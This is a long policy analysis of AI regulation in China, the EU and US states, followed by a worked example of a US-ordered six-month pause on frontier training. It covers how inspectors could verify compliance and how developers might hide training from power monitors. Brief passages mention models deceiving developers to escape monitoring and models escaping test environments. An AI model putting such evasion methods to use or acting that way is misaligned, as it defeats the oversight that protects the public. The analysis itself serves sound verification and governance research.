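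Under technical guidance published in 2024, a company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

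A Chinese developer must get this approval before releasing a chatbot to the public, and American law has no equivalent requirement. However, most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. So the system gives officials firm control over releases but does not limit the size of a training run.

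### Human-like AI services

In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and form emotional ties with users. The draft would have required companies to:

- make clear to users that they are talking to an AI;
- remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use;
- have a person take over the conversation if a user threatens suicide;
- get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child;
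- carry out a security assessment once a service has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Before then, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable the human-like custom agents that users could create in their apps. The draft did not ban such agents, so the companies probably decided that removing them was cheaper or safer than supervising huge numbers of user-created characters.

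The two companies compete fiercely for chatbot users, and either might have hesitated to give up a popular feature alone, but the common deadline meant that neither had to. This parallel duty produced much the same result as mutual restraint, although it covered only one consumer feature and left both companies free to build more capable models.

### Unpublished instructions to Chinese companies

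Chinese officials also direct companies without publishing an order. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The report relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, and the CAC published no instruction to the companies. In July, the CAC had announced that it had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a different chip.

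Another case is closer to a joint pause, but the evidence of official direction is weaker. During the national university entrance exams in June 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot switched off features that could answer questions from photographs. Notices in some of the apps cited exam fairness. The companies acted at the same time, so observers reasonably suspected an official instruction, but nobody published one. They might have acted on their own to avoid blame for cheating.

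Each company gave up little in these cases. Losing photo recognition for a few days does a company almost no harm, and the chip instruction served a national policy of buying Chinese chips. The government could probably make its developers pause training together, since it can also threaten their registrations and their executives. But neither case shows it asking them to give up progress in AI for the sake of safety.

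### The state frontier laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act originally differed a lot from SB 53, but New York amended its act in 2026 to follow California's more closely. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ calculations | More than 10²⁶ calculations |
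| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
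| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

California requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether a model is safe enough to use, protects the model's weights, and uses outside evaluators. A developer could truthfully report that it uses outside evaluators very little. Because each company writes its own framework, two developers can obey the same law with very different safety thresholds. If one promises to stop at a certain level of danger and the other promises only to hold a meeting, California can enforce both promises but cannot require the developers to make the same one.

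The revenue threshold also leaves a gap. A startup that had raised billions but had annual revenue of only $100 million could train a model as powerful as OpenAI's. In California it would owe some basic transparency and reporting duties, but it would not have to publish a framework. This protects newcomers from heavy compliance costs, which partly answers the complaint that regulation favors incumbents. However, large developers could lose ground to a well-funded startup if the duties became expensive.

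California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured no one, so a similar attack would probably have to qualify under another heading, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer's lawyers could easily argue that the attack did not meet that test.

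Both laws create parallel duties. They could help developers learn a little from one another, because from 2027 California's emergency services office must publish anonymized summaries of the incident reports it receives. Developers could then learn about a common failure without exchanging information directly and risking antitrust claims. But neither state can suspend a model under these laws just because it is advancing too quickly, and the penalties are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue.

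### The federal effort to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws, and Republican leaders have tried several times. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried and failed to attach an override to the annual defense bill.

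President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 to pressure the states directly. He told the attorney general to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws also risked losing some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a single national framework that would replace many state rules.

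An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. It could argue that California's SB 53 compels speech by making companies publish safety information, or that it regulates business in other states. The speech argument is stronger, but courts often accept factual disclosure rules. No court appears to have blocked SB 53 so far.

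The Democratic majorities that take over Congress in January are unlikely to override state laws without replacing them with strong federal duties, and Trump could veto a bill that imposed those duties. The state laws will therefore probably remain in force for some time.

Congress could override state AI laws and still help coordination if it also set a national standard. Developers would then face one set of tests and one regulator, which Congress could empower to delay every large developer's next model. An override without a replacement would remove most of the parallel duties that American developers have today.

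### Whether companies leave or withhold products

Companies often warn that strict rules will drive them away, but most recorded cases involve delays or missing features rather than full withdrawal. In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave, and it later signed the code of practice.

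| Company | What it withheld | Rules involved | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | ChatGPT in Italy | Data protection | About four weeks |
| Google, 2023 | Bard chatbot in the EU | Data protection | About two months after its wider release |
| Meta, 2024 | Meta AI assistant in the EU | Data protection | About nine months after it paused the launch |
| Apple, 2024 | Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU | Competition rules for digital platforms | About five months after the US launch |
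| Meta, from 2024 | Licenses for its multimodal Llama models in the EU | Data protection | Still withheld in the next generation, in 2025 |

OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy because the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI restored the service after adding privacy notices and an age check. In the other cases, the companies chose to wait, and they sometimes had commercial reasons to blame regulation for a delay. For example, some products may not have been ready for every European language.

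The best evidence for the companies' warning is the license for Meta's Llama models that process images as well as text. Meta refused to license these models to individuals and companies based in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. European developers lost access to useful open models that their American competitors could keep building on.

Google did leave a market where it trailed the local leader, Baidu, when it closed its censored Chinese search engine in 2010 after a cyberattack and a long dispute with the government. But Europe is worth much more to today's AI developers than China was to Google then, and many of their headquarters and staff are in California. A developer that moved its offices to Texas would probably still have duties under SB 53 if it served Californians.

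So the warning is credible for individual products but much less so for whole markets. A government that wants safer releases might even intend some withholding, because a company that cannot show its model is safe should not be selling it. Virkkunen similarly said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

A developer can respond to European product rules by launching in Europe six months late, but a delay would not satisfy a law that limited the size of training runs. The developer would have to comply, challenge the law in court or move the training run to another country. Moving would require a new site with enough power and chips, which could take years to build. If the United States passed the law, the developer might also need export licenses for any chips and model weights it took with it.

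## A worked example: ordering five developers to pause training together

No law in force in Europe, China or the American states would stop a large training run. Suppose that in January 2027 the US government wants OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI to suspend all training runs above a stated size for six months, while still selling their existing models. It would try to make them hold back together by imposing the same duty on all five on the same day.

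### Defining a covered run

The obvious rule is a ceiling on calculations, and it would have to count all the computing that goes into a model and its descendants. Officials could borrow the figure of 10²⁶ from the California and New York laws. But if the limit applied to each run separately, a developer could perform 10²⁷ calculations in eleven runs just under it, each starting from the model that the last one produced.

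The ceiling would still allow a lot of useful research. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research when it delayed pretraining its next model, and that Amodei acknowledged this would recover some of the lost time. In six months, researchers could test many ideas on small models and use the best ones in the first large run afterwards.

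*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines a pause as a period when developers may use their chips only for inference (running a finished model to answer requests), and only for outside customers. Any other chips would have to sit idle, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a job was large enough to count.

The group admits this leaves gaps. Developers could generate training data before the pause and use it afterwards, and their engineers could keep making models cheaper to run. A developer could also let an outside firm use its model to produce training data and then buy that data, so the group would ban such purchases and any training on customers' data. The rule would also stop safety research that needs many chips. The group would like to allow that research, but thinks regulators would struggle to tell it apart from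 work that makes models more capable.

The start date also affects how much each developer loses. A pause from 1 January would stop Anthropic just as it plans to begin pretraining, while a rival that had finished a run in December would have a new model to sell all spring. Congress could help by requiring developers to register large runs in advance, so that officials would know every developer's schedule when choosing a date.

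### The legal basis and the orders

AI Futures Project thinks the government could require a pause today with essentially no further preparation. That is administratively plausible but legally doubtful, because the proposal mentions the Defense Production Act (DPA) only in passing and concedes that some of its options may need Congress to act. The DPA's allocation power is the closest fit in existing law, but it is due to expire on 11 December. Export controls can stop a developer from selling a new model to foreigners but not from training it.

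A new statute would need to explicitly authorize an agency to suspend training above a threshold, for every developer at once and for a limited time. The FRONTIER Act, the pending House bill, would allow an agency to suspend one company's AI development but would need a procedure for suspending a whole class of companies. Amodei has proposed a similar power. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek article on his essay, his fifth principle is a power to block the training or use of a model when its capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress on safeguards. However, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable".

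Officials should send all five orders at the same hour, since a developer with a week's warning could rush to finish a training run. The orders should also name the cloud companies that rent chips to developers. Antitrust law would be a minor problem because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals.

Sudden orders carry a legal risk. Anthropic won its due process claim in California partly because the Pentagon had excluded it without first letting it respond. Congress could authorize an immediate suspension and guarantee each developer a hearing within, say, ten days.

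### The first request for a stay

At least one developer would probably sue and ask a judge to suspend the order. Without a new statute, it would have a strong argument that the government lacked authority, and it could say that money would not make up for months lost in a fast-moving race. The government could cite the D.C. Circuit's refusal in April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion during a war, but that case concerned military purchasing, and a training pause would reach much further into the companies' private business.

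A stay for one developer would undermine the whole pause, because the other four would be holding back while a competitor trained. Suppose, for illustration, that the five companies sue in five courts and that each has an independent 20% chance of winning a stay. The chance that at least one wins is 67%. If one court decided all five cases in a single ruling, the chance would be closer to 20%.

Congress could therefore send every challenge to one court, as it did in the 2018 supply-chain law, and require a decision within a few weeks. It could also write the law so that a ruling releasing one developer releases all five. That would protect the companies that obeyed, but any developer could then end the pause for everyone by winning an early ruling.

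### What inspectors could see

Outsiders have to take a developer's word that it has paused. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary critical of Anthropic's delay, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It still argues that Anthropic did delay something, because the company also disclosed the delay in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A government enforcing a pause would want much better evidence, which it could get by combining several sources.

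| Source | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | How much computing power a developer has | What the chips are doing |
| Data-center power | Patterns typical of large training runs | Well-disguised runs and unmetered sites |
| Cloud records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | The purpose of the work; chips the developer owns |
| Staff reports | Secret projects and false records | Work that only a few loyal people know about |
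| Resident evaluators | Job schedules, code and internal plans | Whatever the company keeps from them |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using the records for what it calls compute accounting. Data-center operators register their workloads and show that a large enough share of their chip-hours went to something other than a large training run.

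For a frontier developer, that share would have to be close to 100%. A hypothetical developer with a million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, could perform about 6.3 × 10²⁷ calculations in six months. If inspectors accounted for 95% of the chip-hours, the remaining 5% would be enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, three times the limit. Inspectors would have to account for more than 98% to rule out a run of 10²⁶.

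The 2025 paper also proposes dividing chips into small pods and restricting the connections between them, so that the pods cannot exchange training updates fast enough to work as one large cluster. Inspectors could check this with cameras and site visits, without seeing any code. But rewiring a large data center takes time, so the method works better if the government prepares before it announces a pause.

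The most encouraging recent research tries to detect training from a facility's electricity use. When thousands of chips train a model together, they work in sync, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for that rhythm in simulated data. Their method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They then tried eight ways to hide a run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step succeeded, hiding the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs.

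In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. If that held for a frontier model, a run that normally took two months would take roughly four to seven on the same chips, so a cheating developer might not finish until the pause was over.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current feeding a real chip for 23.4 hours and trained a monitor to recognize permitted work. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training he had tried to disguise. But it learns what permitted work looks like from a recording. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training, so an inspector would have to supervise the recording.

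The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, a rate of almost three a day. Inspectors with thousands of sensors would have to ignore isolated alarms and respond when many went off together, as they probably would during a large training run. One study used simulated facilities and the other used about a day of recordings, so a government should test both methods in a working data center before relying on them.

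A secret training run may be harder to hide from employees than from meters. If 100 employees know about a run and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so 2% may be low, although a developer could choose its most loyal staff for the work. AI Futures Project thinks that staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify a pause if the penalties were harsh, but would prefer to have auditors inside the companies as well.

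The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are not getting the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. That concern is reasonable, and a statute could address it by giving inspectors a right of entry but binding them to strict confidentiality. It could also reward employees who report a breach.

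Inspectors should not rely only on a company's own logs, because a developer may not know everything that happens on its systems. The nonprofits suing the five developers say that OpenAI did not discover the July attack on Hugging Face until days after it happened (Irreplaceable Education Fund).

If officials could not trust any of this, they could use a much cruder method. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes states switching off their chips and letting inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. This would be very hard to evade, but it would cut off income from existing models, so a six-month pause would cost each developer roughly half a year's AI revenue.

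### What a breach would cost

A company that cares only about money will comply if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. The figures below are illustrative and describe a developer with $70 billion in yearly revenue.

A fine of 3% of revenue, the EU's maximum for breaches of its duties on AI models, would come to $2.1 billion. If the developer thought it had an even chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $1.05 billion. If a secret training run gave it a three-month lead worth $1 billion a month in extra profit, it would gain $3 billion, nearly three times the expected fine. Even with perfect inspection, the developer would pay $2.1 billion and still come out $900 million ahead.

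At even odds, the fine deters cheating only if the lead is worth less than $350 million a month, or about 6% of the developer's monthly revenue. Nobody outside the companies knows what a lead is worth. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Investors seemed less worried, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. If a lead raised the value of a $900 billion company by 1%, its shareholders would gain $9 billion.

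An order to stop serving customers would be a much stronger deterrent than the fine. A developer with $70 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $192 million a day, so an 11-day shutdown would cost it more than the fine.

| Penalty | Amount | Expected cost at even odds | Deters a $3 billion gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum DPA fine | $10,000 | $5,000 | No |
| 3% of yearly revenue | $2.1 billion | $1.05 billion | No |
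| 18-day shutdown | $3.5 billion | $1.7 billion | No |
| 32-day shutdown | $6.1 billion | $3.1 billion | Barely |
| 60-day shutdown | $11.5 billion | $5.8 billion | Yes |

These amounts are lost revenue. The developer would save some running costs while its service was off, but it could also lose customers permanently.

A law could also require the developer to delete any model it trained in breach of the pause, leaving it with only what its engineers had learned from the secret run. The Federal Trade Commission has already made companies delete algorithms built from improperly collected data. Congress could add a daily fine based on revenue and prison for executives who knowingly approved a hidden run. Prison would probably matter most to those executives, since shareholders would pay the fine.

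### Firms that would cheat and firms that want assurance

The calculation so far assumes that every developer would rather train while its rivals pause. Some may prefer that everyone pause, and fear only pausing alone. The two tables show what each kind of firm gets, in illustrative billions of dollars, including the value it places on safety.

**A firm that would cheat anyway**

| | All rivals pause | Rivals train |
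|---|---|---|
| The firm pauses | 4 | 0 |
| The firm trains | 7 | 2 |

This firm does better by training, whether or not its rivals pause. If they pause, it gains $3 billion by cheating, so only an expected penalty above $3 billion would deter it. Telling it that the others will obey makes cheating more attractive.

**A firm that would hold back if the others did**

| | All rivals pause | Rivals train |
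|---|---|---|
| The firm pauses | 8 | 0 |
| The firm trains | 7 | 2 |

The only change is that this firm values a joint pause at $8 billion, because it takes the danger more seriously. It will pause if it is sure that its four rivals will too. If it is unsure, it will pause only when it thinks the chance that they all will is above two-thirds. Even if it were 90% confident in each rival and thought their decisions were independent, the chance that all four would pause would be only 66%, just below that threshold.

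The 3% fine is much more useful here. An expected cost of $1.05 billion would not stop the first firm, but it would lower the second firm's threshold from 67% to about 32%, so that firm would need only about 75% confidence that each rival would comply. A modest penalty can therefore sustain a pause among companies that mostly want one. A single company determined to cheat could still end it, because the others would no longer expect everyone to comply.

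OpenAI describes itself as the second kind of firm. *People must remain in control of the future* says the company makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and says this had a "real competitive cost". Anthropic's six-week delay is similar evidence. Both companies acted without any guarantee from their rivals, but they chose how much to give up and for how long, so this is weak evidence of how they would behave in a six-month pause. xAI and Meta have offered less evidence either way. A government that could not tell the two kinds of firm apart would have to set penalties strong enough for the worst firm.

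### Ending the pause

A fixed end date would reassure developers that the government could not hold them back forever, and it would make a judge more likely to accept the order. However, the models might be no safer in July than in January. The developers would also have had six months to collect chips, data and ideas, and all five might start their largest runs ever in the same week. AI Futures Project worries about this kind of rush after a long international agreement, because idle computing power could produce very fast progress once the limits ended. A six-month pause would build up less unused computing power, but it could still end in a rush.

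Congress could end the pause in stages. For example, a developer could resume training at double the old threshold once an independent test showed that its models could not escape a test environment, and at full size after a second test. OpenAI's proposal would similarly make progress past each capability threshold depend on proof of adequate safeguards, starting with whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Officials would have to agree on the tests before the pause began, because afterwards the leading developer would want easy tests and the others might want slow ones. The law should also require a new vote in Congress to extend the pause beyond six months.

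### Competitors outside the order

An order that named only five companies would leave out every other American developer, including well-funded startups. Extending it to anyone who trains above the threshold would easily fix this, but Chinese companies would still be free to continue training.

AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of their progress comes from training on American models' answers and using methods that Americans discovered. On that estimate, a six-month pause would use up about half of that year. If Chinese companies depend less on American work than the group thinks, the pause could erase the lead. The estimate is an untested judgment from a group that favors slowing down, so officials should not plan a pause around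 the full year.

The group adds that China could steal the most advanced models soon after American companies train them, because the companies' security is too weak to keep out a hostile state. A developer that spent the pause protecting its weights might end up with a longer effective lead. This is partly why Anthropic delayed its own run. But a pause has this benefit only if companies use it to improve their security, so the order should require them to.

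Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centers. According to thezvi, he supports three pending bills on this: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. These controls would slow new Chinese training runs but would not remove the chips Chinese companies already have.

The order would cover Meta's next large training run, but it could not recall open-weight models that anyone can already download. Modifying these models takes far less computing power than the threshold, so the pause would do little about the dangers they already pose.

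A developer might also try to train abroad. Six months is too short to build a large data center, but Google and Meta already run some in Europe, and other developers could rent capacity there. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, so an order based on a vaguely worded statute might not cover a training run in Finland. Congress could fix this by writing the statute to cover every run that an American company or its subsidiaries control, wherever the chips are. Moving the company itself would be much harder, because most of its leaders, staff and investors are in the United States. Repeated pauses could still influence where developers build their next data centers.

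### What the government would lose

The government relies on these companies too, as the military's use of Claude in the Iran war showed. A training pause would leave federal agencies with the models they already have, so at first the government would lose little.

Punishing a breach would be harder. Officials might hesitate to shut down a developer for 32 days if its models were finding flaws in hospital and power-grid software, and the developer would know this. Exempting federal agencies from the shutdown would help, and it would barely weaken the penalty if federal contracts were a small part of the developer's revenue, as Anthropic's Pentagon contract was. Exempting every private company that uses AI for cyber defense would weaken the penalty much more.

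The Pentagon might also ask for an exemption so that one developer could keep training a military model. That would be hard to refuse during a war. But the developer could use what it learned in its commercial models, and the other four would then have good reason to demand the same treatment.

### Whether a determined government could do it

The physical facts favor the government. There are only five main targets, and a frontier training run is difficult to hide because it needs huge amounts of electricity, thousands of chips and many skilled people. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours when it faced serious penalties in June. AI Futures Project points out that a limit on computing would also apply to every developer equally, which makes it a poor way to punish a company the president dislikes. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic say they want shared rules, so the government might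 have to force only some of the five.

The case against the order is legal, political and practical. No existing statute clearly authorizes a training pause, and a judge could suspend the order within weeks. Trump has rejected new limits and could veto a bill granting the power to order a pause. Officials would need hundreds of technically skilled inspectors and would have to recruit some of them from the companies under inspection. Chinese developers would be catching up during the pause, and the pressure to end it early would grow every month.

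Under present law, a president willing to threaten export controls could probably stop large training runs for a few weeks, mainly because companies would hesitate to defy him before a court ruled. A six-month pause would almost certainly need an act of Congress. The United States could probably enforce such a pause on all five developers once, if it had that act, required the deletion of forbidden models, and took a few months to install meters and train inspectors. A second pause would be harder, because China would be closer to catching up and the developers would have had time to plan around the rules.
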